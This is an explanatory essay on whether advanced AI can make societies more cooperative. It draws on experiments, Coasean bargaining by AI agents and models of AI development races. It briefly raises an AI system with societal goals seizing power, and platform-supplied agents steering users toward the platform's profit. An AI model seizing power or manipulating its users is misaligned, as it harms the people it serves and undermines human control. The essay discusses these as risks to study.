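# Whether advanced AI can make societies more cooperative and attentive to others' wellbeing

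## What cooperation and concern for others mean, and how AI could affect them

Researchers in economics, psychology, sociology and computer science study how artificial intelligence affects human cooperation. AI systems already select what people see online, help them write and make decisions, and allocate resources among them. Researchers want to know whether more capable systems will lead people to work together more often and be more considerate of one another's wellbeing.

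Some informed people expect AI to make it easier to find partners, reach agreements and enforce them, while others expect it to strengthen whatever self-interest and competitive pressure a society already has. There is evidence for both views. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, reviewed the research and concluded that AI's effect on cooperation depends on people's expectations, their incentives and the institutions around them, and is not consistently positive or negative.

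Part of the disagreement is about those incentives more than the technology. *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient by writers with a background in AI, argues that no fundamental obstacle prevents machine learning from serving human flourishing. Yet it accepts that profit, research novelty and user engagement drive AI development now. People also disagree partly because they may mean any of three things when they ask whether AI will make a society "more cooperative".

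### Behaviour, motive and outcome

*Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups* (Van Lange and Bergmann, 2026) defines cooperation in most economic games as behaviour that provides good outcomes for others at some cost to oneself. Yasseri and colleagues also use the word only for actions, so they can apply it to machines without assuming that machines have human motives.

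Concern for others is a desire for someone else to do well. Nobody can observe that desire directly, so economists often use the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much to give to a stranger who can do nothing in return. In *The determinants of trust*, Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) ran the game with 7,236 adults in six rich countries. On average, people gave away 4.3 of their 10 units, and only 9% gave nothing. The measure is imperfect because someone may give out of a sense of fairness without caring much about the recipient, and Kovacs and colleagues say they cannot separate the two motives.

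Collective wellbeing is an outcome in which the members of a group end up better off. Philosophers and psychologists don't agree on a theory of wellbeing, but the essay in The Gradient lists ingredients that few would dispute, such as supportive relationships, meaningful work and a sense of growth. Most experiments count money or tokens instead, which makes results easy to compare but leaves out much of what people value.

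Group lending in Sierra Leone shows how cooperation, concern for others and success can occur separately. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, 2026) studies people who borrow together, typically in groups of five. If the group fails to repay in full, every member loses access to future credit. Members cover for those who pay late, and they embarrass and ostracise those who don't do their share. So a borrower may repay because she wants her next loan or fears her neighbours, without caring much about them. A group whose members repay most of the loan has cooperated a good deal but still loses its credit. And a borrower who cares deeply about the others may pay nothing because she had a bad month.

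An AI system could change any one of these without changing the other two. For example, software that reminds borrowers of the due date might well increase repayments without making anyone kinder.

### The social dilemma

The loan groups face a social dilemma. *Human Cooperation and the Crises of Climate Change, COVID-19, and Misinformation* (Van Lange and Rand, 2022) defines this as a situation in which each person can gain, often in the short term, by not cooperating, but everyone ends up worse off if nobody cooperates.

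The standard laboratory version is the public goods game. Four players hold 10 tokens each, and each decides how many to pay into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whether or not they paid in. One token in the pot therefore becomes 1.6 tokens, and each player receives 0.4 of a token. Written out, a player who contributes *c* ends with

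10 − *c* + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

If all four contribute everything, the pot of 40 grows to 64 and each player ends with 16. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If three contribute everything and the fourth nothing, the pot of 30 grows to 48 and each player receives 12. The three contributors end with 12, while the fourth ends with 22 because she also kept her original 10. She is free riding, which means benefiting from others' contributions without contributing herself.

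| Other players who contribute all 10 tokens | Result for a player who contributes 10 | Result for a player who keeps 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 |

A player ends up with 6 more tokens by keeping her money, whatever the others do. But if all four players keep their money, each ends up with 10 tokens when they could have had 16.

The dilemma arises whenever the multiplier is greater than 1, so that the group gains from contributions, and smaller than the number of players, so that the contributor loses. Changing the rules can remove it. In the game above, a player gains 0.6 by withholding a token, so a reliable fine of more than 0.6 per token withheld would make full contribution the selfish choice. Such a fine would raise cooperation and collective income without anyone needing to care about anyone else. Mechanism design is the study of how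 to choose rules like this, which lead self-interested people to produce a good collective result.

### What people do

Many people are conditional cooperators: they cooperate as long as others do. Kovacs and colleagues ran a public goods game with the same numbers as the example and asked participants how much they would pay in for each possible average contribution by the other three. About 82% gave more when others gave more, 15% did not react, and 3% gave less. The 82% includes people whose giving rose only slightly, so it probably overstates how many would match their partners closely. But the general pattern is robust. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications of an earlier experiment, with more than 7,000 individual observations, and found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and that free riding was frequent.

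The broadest evidence comes from *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025), which put one choice to some 50,000 people in 125 countries. In the American version, a participant could take $100, or take $70 and trigger a $400 donation to a climate charity if an anonymous compatriot also took $70. Worldwide, 69% chose the smaller sum, with rates ranging from 28% in Egypt to above 90% in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan. Because the donation requires both people to cooperate, pairs succeed less often than individuals cooperate. Fewer than half of pairs trigger the donation where 69% of people cooperate, and only 8% do where 28% cooperate.

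The 69% is limited evidence because participants had little or no money at stake. The researchers paid out in one randomly drawn country, and there only to one participant in ten, so the $30 sacrifice had an expected cost of about three cents. In eleven countries the choice was hypothetical. The benefit of cooperating also goes mostly to outsiders, an effect economists call an externality (a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision). The two players make the most money when both refuse, so the experiment measures concern for distant strangers as well as willingness to cooperate. Still, Andre and colleagues found that countries with higher rates of cooperation also have more blood donation and COVID-19 vaccination, which suggests that the answers reflect real behavior.

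A later paper by the same economists, *Homo cooperans* (2026), covers 101,123 people and reports a misperception that matters for conditional cooperators. Participants expected only 47% of their compatriots to cooperate, according to a summary from one author's university (Frankfurt School, *Homo cooperans*, 2026). Simple information about what others do and think led more people to cooperate.

When people play public goods games repeatedly, their contributions tend to fall. *Empirically testing a relationship between cooperation and the prime numbers* has data from an unusually long series of these games. Participants gave an average of 6.53 tokens in the first period, 1.64 in the ninth and 1.07 in the twenty-seventh. The median player gave nothing from the third period on, but about a fifth of participants still gave something at the end.

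Researchers disagree about the cause. Van Lange and Rand point out that a player in this game cannot respond to the free rider alone. She can only cut her contribution to everyone, and other conditional cooperators then react to her cut. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) found in *The stability of conditional cooperation* that people's dispositions also shift. A significant fraction of conditional cooperators became outright free riders during their experiment, and the reverse rarely happened.

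Sabin and colleagues attribute declining repayment to fatigue. They followed 1,589 loan groups in Sierra Leone for up to five years and found that repayment started high and fell month by month. When a new loan began and staff reminded members of their responsibilities, the share of the scheduled money that groups paid rose by about 4 percentage points, compared with an average monthly fall of 0.6 points. It then fell again, faster with each new loan, even among the 197 groups that lasted through five loans. Borrowers described themselves as "lethargic" or "tired of paying". Accurate information should slow the decline if the cause is pessimism about others, while reminders should help if the cause is fatigue. In this study, though, the effect of reminders wore off more quickly with each new loan.

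Reputation and sanctions promote cooperation better than goodwill alone. Van Lange and Rand describe an experiment in which cooperation stayed stable in a public goods game with 1,000 players because each also played a repeated two-person game with another member, who could hold them to account. Outside the laboratory, a programme to prevent blackouts tripled participation by having residents sign up on publicly posted sheets.

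Punishment can, however, weaken cooperation when the punisher profits from it. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* pools four experiments with 3,099 participants, who were less likely to split $20 evenly when the person policing them was paid for punishing. This finding is relevant to any arrangement in which a company earns money from penalties its software imposes.

All this concerns people within one group. Van Lange and Bergmann argue from decades of research that cooperation between groups is more fragile. Two individuals can repay each other directly, feel empathy and come to feel safe together, but members of different groups often mistrust each other intuitively from the start and favour their own side. Each side then takes the other's favouritism as proof that its mistrust was justified.

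Competition between groups can produce cooperation within them. Puurtinen and Mappes (2008) found that it raised both contributions within groups and overall productivity in a public goods experiment. A tool that helps one group cooperate may therefore help or harm people outside it.

### How AI systems learn, and the positions they can occupy

As of December 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. More than a billion people use AI. Methods for making these systems reliably pursue what their designers intend are still imperfect.

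Some of the systems that researchers have built for social dilemmas use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error to choose actions that bring a higher numerical reward. The system observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that assigns to each situation an action, or a probability for each possible action. The policy may be close to random at first, and the training algorithm adjusts it over thousands or millions of rounds to make actions with good results more likely. Few people would play a million rounds of a public goods game, so researchers usually train the system in a simulation with artificial players and then test it with people. The risk is that real people behave differently from the simulated players.

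The choice of reward largely determines what the system learns. In the four-player game, a learner rewarded for its own tokens will tend to learn to keep them, since each token it contributes lowers its own total by 0.6. A learner rewarded for the group's total will tend to learn to contribute, since each contributed token raises that total by 0.6. This second learner cooperates because of the reward its designers chose, so its behaviour is not evidence of a motive like human concern. Developers also use reinforcement learning on chatbots, with rewards that come from people's ratings of answers or from automatic checks.

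An AI system can enter a social dilemma from several positions:

- As a rule-setter, or social planner, it chooses the taxes, shares or penalties for a whole group.
- As a fellow member, it contributes or free rides alongside people, who may copy it, reward it or exploit it.
- As an adviser or delegate, it serves one person, by recommending a move or by acting in that person's place.
- As a mediator, it works between people who disagree and looks for terms or wording that both sides can accept.
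- As an everyday companion, it talks with someone over weeks or months and may change how that person treats others.
- As a ranker or price-setter, it orders the posts in a feed or sets what sellers charge, often for people who never chose to deal with it.

An AI system's effect depends as much on its position as on its ability. A rule-setter can raise a group's income without changing anyone's motives, while a companion might change motives with no visible effect on income. A delegate can do its job perfectly and still leave the group worse off. In the game above, a delegate that counted only its client's tokens would keep all 10, and four such delegates would leave their clients with 10 tokens each instead of 16.

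## The argument that AI makes cooperation cheaper

If the four delegates in the public goods game could first sign a binding agreement to contribute, every client would end up with 16 tokens instead of 10. Some researchers think people fail to make agreements like this one mainly because finding partners, settling terms and enforcing the result cost too much. They expect AI to do that work cheaply.

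### Cooperative AI

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a research programme on this idea. They define Cooperative AI as research that tries to help individuals, whether humans or machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They say cooperation depends on understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and illustrate these with self-driving cars.

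Driving requires understanding other road users, for instance recognising that a pedestrian looking at a phone may not have noticed the car. It also requires communication, such as warning the cars behind about debris on the road, and commitment, meaning promises that others can rely on. A driver may gladly let another car into her lane, but only if it then moves on. Institutions are the norms and rules that shape what everyone does, such as a congestion charge. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that people could decide what an institution should achieve and leave the design to an AI system. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train AI planners to do roughly that.

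Cooperation in social dilemmas depends on commitment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard two-player version, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Dafoe and colleagues point out that better understanding or communication would not help, because both players already know everything about the game. An unconditional promise to cooperate also fails, since the other player can exploit it. But if one player can bind herself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other's best choice is to cooperate. Some American states have made this kind of promise for presidential elections, agreeing to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have promised the same.

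Such promises usually need lawyers, courts or a trusted third party. Dafoe and colleagues expect software to help, for example through contracts that execute themselves when their conditions are met. Dafoe, Bachrach and colleagues (2021) took the case to a wider audience with *Cooperative AI*, published in Nature. They argued that AI assistants and recommendation algorithms dealt with billions of people a day yet had little understanding of humans. Language models have since narrowed that gap considerably. An AI agent can now ask someone what she wants and negotiate for her, so a more ambitious version of the argument is now worth taking seriously.

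### Putting a price on harm

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict privately if the law made clear who held which rights and transaction costs were low. Transaction costs are the costs of finding the people to deal with, bargaining with them and enforcing the agreement. They may be trivial between two neighbours, but among thousands of people they often exceed what the parties could gain, so governments step in with bans and taxes instead.

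Seb Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could lower these costs enough for private deals to replace many of those rules. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has a personal agent that learns their preferences in detail, such as whether they tolerate loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. A family with an asthmatic child might use its agent to ask a high price for diesel fumes. A delivery company's agent would see that price when planning a route, and the company would either pay the family and its neighbours or send its lorry another way. The fee gives the company a reason to take account of the fumes, which are an externality. If a neighbour in labour needed to reach hospital, the agents would waive the charge.

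Krier expects agents to organise groups as well. If a factory proposed to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost at once and name a collective price. Obadia's (2026) thesis for a programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, starts from the premise that AI is collapsing transaction costs.

### A factory and 10,000 residents

Suppose a factory gains $60,000 by polluting, and the pollution costs each of 10,000 residents $10. The residents lose $100,000 in total, so the two sides together would be $40,000 better off if the factory stopped. If the law allows the factory to pollute, the residents could pay it to stop, and any price between $60,000 and $100,000 would leave both sides better off.

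If bargaining costs each resident $5 in time spent on meetings and forms, the negotiation costs $50,000 in total. That is more than the $40,000 at stake, so no deal is worthwhile and the factory carries on. If AI agents cut the cost to $0.50 per resident, the negotiation costs $5,000 and leaves $35,000 for the two sides to share. At the lowest price the factory would accept, each resident pays it $6, spends $0.50 on bargaining and avoids $10 of harm, for a net gain of $3.50.

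The law might instead give the residents a right to clean air. The factory would then need their consent to pollute. They would want at least $100,000 for it, which is more than the $60,000 the factory would gain, so the air would stay clean without any bargaining.

| Who holds the right | Bargaining costs $5 per resident | Bargaining costs $0.50 per resident |
|---|---|---|
| The factory may pollute | Pollution continues and residents lose $100,000 | Pollution stops and residents pay at least $65,000, including bargaining |
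| The residents may forbid pollution | No pollution, and residents pay nothing | No pollution, and residents pay nothing |

So cheap bargaining makes the amount of pollution depend less on the law, but the law still decides who pays.

### Free riding among the residents

The $35,000 depends on the residents paying. A resident who ignores the negotiation while her neighbours buy off the factory still avoids the $10 of harm but pays nothing, so she gains $10 instead of $3.50. Her $6 is one ten-thousandth of the sum and will almost never decide whether the deal succeeds, and every other resident can reason the same way.

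The incentive to contribute is far weaker than in the laboratory public goods game. If the factory cut its pollution in proportion to the money it received, a dollar from one resident would prevent about $1.67 of harm. But that benefit would be spread over 10,000 people, so she would get back less than two hundredths of a cent. A contributor in the four-player game gets back 0.4 of each token. An agent that served only its client would tell the resident to keep her money.

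*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of companies that automate too much. Each company's automation reduces demand for the other companies' products, and the automating company bears only part of that loss. Even if negotiating took no money or effort, each company would still do best by automating, whatever the others did. According to the paper, Coase himself accepted that private bargaining breaks down when there are very many parties.

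A conditional contract, in which each agent pledges $6 only if all 10,000 residents pledge, would do better. A resident who refused would lose the clean air, so she would have a selfish reason to sign. But one resident who doesn't mind the smoke, or who wants a discount, could stop the whole deal. If the contract needed only 9,500 signatures, at about $6.32 each, 500 people could get clean air without paying, and everyone would like to be among them. Communities often avoid this problem by taxing everybody, which requires an authority that can bind people who never agreed. AI agents would make the contract easier to write and check, but Krier goes too far when he claims that coalitions of agents "solve the collective action problem instantly".

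### Tools for reaching and keeping agreements

Researchers have sketched several tools that would each lower a particular transaction cost. A facilitation tool would interview from three to 300 people separately, work out where they agree and disagree, and redraft a proposal until everyone could accept it. Of the proposed tools, this is the closest to existing technology. The Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for divided groups, already does a version of it.

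In an automated negotiation, each side would have its own AI delegate, and a neutral system would mediate between them. Negotiators often hide how much they would concede because the other side could take advantage of it. A neutral system could hear both sides in confidence and propose only deals that both prefer to no deal. That would make honesty safer, though not always the best strategy. Dafoe and colleagues note that mathematical results limit what any procedure can achieve with self-interested people, who may gain by misreporting what they want.

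Some deals never happen because neither party could afford to enforce them. An AI arbitrator named in the contract could read the terms, collect records, question both parties and release money held in escrow, and either party could pay more for a human to review the decision. AI arbitration would probably work best for digital services, since an AI system can check a server log more easily than it can resolve conflicting accounts of why a roof leaks.

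Confidential verification would help parties who keep secrets from each other. Two companies or governments would agree on a list of questions and let an AI auditor examine one side's files. The auditor would report its answers and whether it had seen everything it asked for, and its operators would then delete the data. If it worked, confidential verification could resolve conflicts in which each side would cooperate once assured that the other would too. It is also the hardest of these tools to build, because a party can cheat by supplying fabricated files.

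### AI agents in markets

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) predicts savings when AI agents enter ordinary markets. An agent can compare thousands of offers and keep many negotiations open at once, because it is limited by computing power rather than by a person's time. It is also less likely to fall for contracts designed to exploit human mistakes, such as phone plans that people choose because they misjudge how much they will call.

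Agents could also make better market rules practical. Economists have known since 1962 of a procedure for matching two groups, such as workers and employers, so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their matches. Each participant has to rank the options, which is too much work when there are thousands of options. An agent could draw up the ranking from a conversation with the participant.

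But the savings may not last, because everyone else has agents too. When AI lets people write tailored job applications with almost no effort, employers receive far more of them and have trouble picking the right candidate. An application used to show that the applicant cared enough to spend an evening on it. A reader commenting on Krier's essay at the Cosmos Institute, which published it, similarly argued that some transaction costs are useful because bearing them reveals what people want or can do. The reader suggested that AI interviewers might help, and expected an arms race with an unpredictable result.

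Shahidi and colleagues think platforms will respond by reintroducing some of the expense and effort that AI removes. A social network might charge for each post, or require proof that a human wrote it. Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, already lets site owners charge AI agents that crawl their pages. These measures may work well, but with them dealing with other people will still take some money or effort, and it probably should.

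Price differences between sellers persisted after the arrival of the internet, although many economists had predicted that they would disappear because anyone could find the cheapest offer. Shahidi and colleagues warn that sellers may respond to capable AI agents by hiding the true price in more elaborate ways, and they consider the net effect on welfare an open empirical question.

### Unequal people with unequal agents

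A price measures how much someone would pay, which depends on how much money they have. Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who sells a rich factory the right to pollute because he needs cash now. Both sides agree to the deal, but the price reflects the farmer's poverty more than the harm from the pollution. Krier proposes using prices for commercial matters, such as delivery routes, and equal votes for questions such as the character of a neighbourhood. That seems sensible, but someone has to decide which matters are settled by prices and which by votes, and people will fight over that decision as they fight over planning rules today.

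Krier gives a similar answer on starting rights. Agents can't decide whether residents have a right to quiet or their neighbours a right to make noise, because that is a collective choice. He would begin with the rights that courts have built up over centuries and change them through democratic politics. He admits that this process is slow and often captured by special interests, which is much of the reason he wanted private bargaining. He hopes agents can improve it by representing citizens' views continuously instead of once every few years.

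Rich people might also have better agents. Krier replies that the technology will become cheap, and compares agents to phones, since a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Krier adds that governments could give poorer people vouchers for an agent. Shahidi and colleagues partly support this view, since software costs almost nothing to copy, while the best human negotiators are scarce. But they add that an agent's performance may depend on how much computing power its owner buys, at least up to a point.

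The evidence so far supports the worry that people with weaker agents will get worse deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week market in December 2025, agents running on the company's AI model Claude bought and sold personal belongings on behalf of 69 employees, who had $100 each. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, agents on stronger models got better prices, and the people with weaker agents did not know they were losing out. This was a small test inside one company, but it suggests that a voucher for a basic agent would not put its holder on equal terms, and that she might never complain. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) also found that AI agents performed poorly at a bargaining task when the parties' situations were asymmetric.

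Who runs the agent also matters. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that a customer brings with her from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends her as a bowling alley lends shoes. The borrowed agent is convenient and has detailed information about the platform, but it may steer her towards whatever earns the platform most. Rothschild adds in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good* that large platforms could stop outside agents from communicating with theirs. Transaction costs would then stay high even with better AI, because the platforms profit from them.

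### Holdouts and rulers

If residents have a right to clean air, the obstacle to a deal is holding out rather than free riding. Suppose the factory gains $150,000 by polluting, and the pollution costs each of the 10,000 residents $10. The factory could compensate them all and still keep $50,000. But if it needs everyone's consent, any resident can demand most of that $50,000 for herself, and the deal fails if the average demand exceeds $15.

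Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each resident privately enters the lowest sum she would accept, and software combines the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He thinks nobody gains by exaggerating, because everyone receives the same price. But if every resident must receive at least her minimum, the most demanding one sets the price for everyone and has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

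Krier's second safeguard is a tax on the value people claim. An owner who says her house is worth $10 million to block a building would owe tax on $10 million. This should discourage bluffing, although it would also penalise someone who sincerely wouldn't leave her home for any market price. Krier would also make a group that vetoes a project compensate the wider public for the benefits lost, such as lower rents.

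Rulers pose a harder problem. Private parties can go to court, but no court stands above the government, so a ruler can promise not to seize people's gains and then seize them anyway. Krier attributes this argument to the economist Daron Acemoglu and answers that public records of deals would make theft more visible and that AI could audit officials automatically. Both would help where courts and elections already constrain the government, but a ruler who can ignore a contract can usually switch off an auditor too. Krier still relies on the state to enforce contracts and to forbid harms that no payment could cover, such as releasing a deadly virus.

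### Cooperation against outsiders

Dafoe and colleagues point out that better cooperation helps those who take part but can hurt everyone else, as when bidders rig an auction or pricing software learns to keep prices high. The skills that help people cooperate can also help them coerce others. Someone who understands what others fear can reassure them or blackmail them, and a device that makes promises credible also makes threats credible. Confidential tools can hide a cartel or a planned coup from the people it would harm.

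Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless suggest that large, widely shared improvements in cooperative ability tend to be good overall. They argue that cooperation benefits its participants by definition, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that should often be smaller. They also expect gains in the ability to coerce to cancel out when everyone has them. Finally, they observe that larger, more inclusive groups have historically tended to prevail over small parasitic ones.

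They call this a hypothesis, and it depends heavily on AI being "widely shared". If every resident and every company has a capable agent, the victims of a cartel can organise too. If companies get agents five years before residents do, the first effect of easier cooperation may be higher prices. The persistent mistrust that Van Lange and Bergmann found between groups is also a reason to expect people to use new tools within their own group first.

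### Whether cheaper deals make people care more

Krier's delivery company avoids the asthmatic child's street because driving there costs money. The child breathes cleaner air, and nobody at the company has to know that she exists. The neighbours who waive their fee for a woman in labour do it because they want her to reach the hospital, and their agents pass on that existing concern. The theory of transaction costs doesn't imply that either arrangement would create concern where there was none.

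If AI agents made successful cooperation more common and visible, they might indirectly lead people to trust each other and want to help. Most people cooperate if they expect others to, but they underestimate how many others would. If software enforces every agreement, though, people learn little about whether a neighbour who keeps her word is kind, because she may only be avoiding a penalty. They would also get less practice at forgiving late payments and doing favours for free. A commenter at the Cosmos Institute wrote that much of this pricing of goods and harms is already possible and that people hate it.

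A different approach is to build concern for others into the AI. *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, from the research group Forethought, proposes that AI systems have "proactive prosocial drives", meaning tendencies to benefit people other than the user, even if this leaves the user slightly worse off. Forethought compares this to a lorry driver who stops to help at a crash even though it will delay him. An AI system working on a housing development might point out a flood risk that nobody had asked about.

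One objection is that AI companies could impose their own values on everyone, or program "prosocial" behaviour that happens to serve their interests. Forethought proposes limiting AI's prosocial drives to uncontroversial ones, which would exclude steering people on abortion, for example. It also proposes that companies publish these drives.

Critics also fear that an AI system with goals for society might seize power to achieve them. Forethought's main reply is to train AI to have habits and virtues, such as pointing out large risks, rather than goals it pursues by any means. It would also give human control and rules against deception priority over these habits. Forethought concedes that these limits reduce the benefits, and that prosocial drives could make it harder to tell whether a misbehaving system is dangerous or just misguided. Companies could therefore leave the drives out of the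 systems they use internally to develop new AI.

When Forethought compared the companies' rules, it read the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude as permitting a limited amount of such behaviour. But it read OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, as barring them from adopting benefit to society as an independent goal.

In the factory example, an agent devoted entirely to one resident would recommend free riding. An agent with some regard for the neighbours might suggest that she pay her $6, and if most agents did so, the air would be clean. But the proposal may be hard to carry out. Krier expects competition to favour agents that serve their own users most loyally, and each resident does best if everyone else's agent is public-spirited and hers is not. Forethought suggests that users might want prosocial AI if they could choose how it treats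 everybody, including when other people are using it, but a customer choosing an agent decides only about her own.

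## The argument that AI strengthens competition and self-interest

A company that sells AI agents has much the same incentive as its customers, because if buyers prefer the agent that serves them most loyally, a company that builds a public-spirited one loses sales. Sceptics expect AI in general to strengthen competition and self-interest in this way. Kentaro Toyama argues that technology magnifies the intentions and abilities people already have. Others argue that developers racing each other will neglect safety, that competition eliminates companies and AI systems whose scruples put them at a disadvantage, or that institutions will stop looking after people they no longer need.

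Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest. For example, a country with a single AI company has no race between domestic companies, but its government might still lose interest in citizens whose work and taxes it no longer needs.

### Amplification

Toyama, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, writes that technology improves results where people are capable and mean well, but that even the best technology fails where they are hostile, indifferent or badly organised. He calls this the Law of Amplification, and applied it to AI in a published debate, *AI in Arts and Entertainment* by Abramovitch, Hervey and colleagues. Face recognition, for example, helps careful police departments find suspects and leads sloppy ones to arrest innocent people. According to Hindi (2026), in *Are we doomed by AI?*, Toyama formed this view at a Microsoft research lab in India,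 where most of his projects had no effect outside the lab.

He had already applied this to cooperation in an interview, strategy+business' *Kentaro Toyama on Why Technology Alone Won't Change the World* (2015). Technology can help a team that already works well together do so even better, but no tool will make rivals cooperate if they don't want to. His own lab posted its research on internal websites and imagined that Microsoft's product groups would ask for it. The websites attracted little interest, and the researchers found that they first had to get to know the product managers and earn their trust. Those managers could have found the research with almost no effort, so this is a small piece of evidence against the idea that high transaction costs are the main barrier to cooperation.

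Toyama bases three predictions about AI on earlier technologies. Factory owners in America replaced workers with machines when they could, so he expects companies to replace illustrators, programmers and actors with AI. He asks why a company would pay a salary for pictures that cost $20 a month. Digital technology did not reduce inequality, so he doesn't expect AI to. Social media gave people more ways to talk to each other but led to more hatred, so he sees no reason to expect better communication to produce empathy.

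He concludes that people should look to changes in law, culture and social norms, rather than to technology, to solve the problems that technology magnifies. His example is the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which he thinks was really about whether those in power would choose to replace people. The writers won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI.

Amplification can explain almost any outcome afterwards. Most participants in the study by Andre and colleagues gave up money for a climate charity, so one could predict that AI will amplify generosity. If AI instead makes people more hostile, one can say that it amplified their hostility. The claim is useful only with a prediction, made in advance, of which human tendencies will dominate. Toyama's three predictions meet this requirement and could turn out to be wrong, so they deserve more attention than the law of amplification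 itself.

Researchers could also test amplification by giving the same tool to groups that cooperate well and groups that cooperate badly. If Toyama is right, the gap between them should widen. But some tools would narrow it, such as software that reliably fined players in the public goods game for keeping their tokens. Four selfish players would then end with 16 tokens each instead of 10, while four players who already contributed everything would stay at 16.

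Toyama could reply that selfish players would never agree to install the software. That is often true, but a government or employer can sometimes install it for them. Amplification therefore seems a reasonable guide to tools that people use as they like, but is less useful for understanding rules that bind them.

### Racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to develop the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

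Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If enmity is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When µ is small, the teams are close in skill and the one that takes the most risks can easily win.

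Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε of risk for nothing. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

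*se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With µ and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, so the risk is 80%. If the two teams disliked each other half as much, they would take full precautions and the risk would be zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams learn how capable they are. Their formulas give these risks for µ = 1:

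| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Information makes things worse because teams can use it to decide when to gamble. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to have a chance, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. The last column is probably closest to AI companies' situation because they now publish test scores for each new model, although they also keep stronger models to themselves.

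Motives play an unusually direct role in the model. When there is no enmity between teams, every team takes full precautions, however many there are. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between competitors, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging teams.

These results depend on the paper's assumptions, and it has no data on real developers. It assumes that every precaution slows a team down, but precautions that make an AI system reliably do what its users ask may also help it sell. It also assumes that nobody punishes a team for causing a disaster. If a court could take from that team as much as a success would have earned it, the team would value causing a disaster at −1 instead of 0. With enmity and µ at 1 and no information, the risk would then fall from 50% to zero for two teams and from 80% to 30% for five. A penalty half that size would cut the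 two-team risk to 17%.

So the race is dangerous partly because its rules don't penalize the winner. But such a penalty would only deter companies that expect someone to be able to collect it. For the worst disasters, governments would have to check the precautions beforehand, and if teams are racing from different countries, their governments would also need to agree with each other.

### Selection

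In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) imagines a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each of which could earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. If every farm runs a waste filter for $300 a month, each earns $700. If one farmer then switches his filter off, he earns $999 while the others earn $699, and they start to copy him.

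When *k* farms run without a filter, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and each of the others earns 700 − *k*. Once 400 farmers, including Steve, have switched off their filters, he earns $600, less than the $700 he would earn if everyone had kept theirs on. But if he alone switched his back on, he would earn $299 less.

So far, the lake is a social dilemma with a thousand players. Alexander also makes a larger claim, that competition eliminates anyone who refuses to sacrifice other values to win. In a contest for profit or power, somebody can usually gain an edge by giving up something else of value, such as clean water or free time. The others must then do the same or fall behind and eventually disappear. This leads to a result that nobody chose and that everyone may hate. Alexander names the process after Moloch, the devouring god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

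Alexander thought a few things had restrained the process. Sometimes resources are plentiful enough that nobody has to compete very hard. Employers need workers who are fed and rested, and companies and politicians have to please customers and voters. People can also coordinate to set limits. He feared that technology would weaken these restraints, for example by giving employers machines that need no rest.

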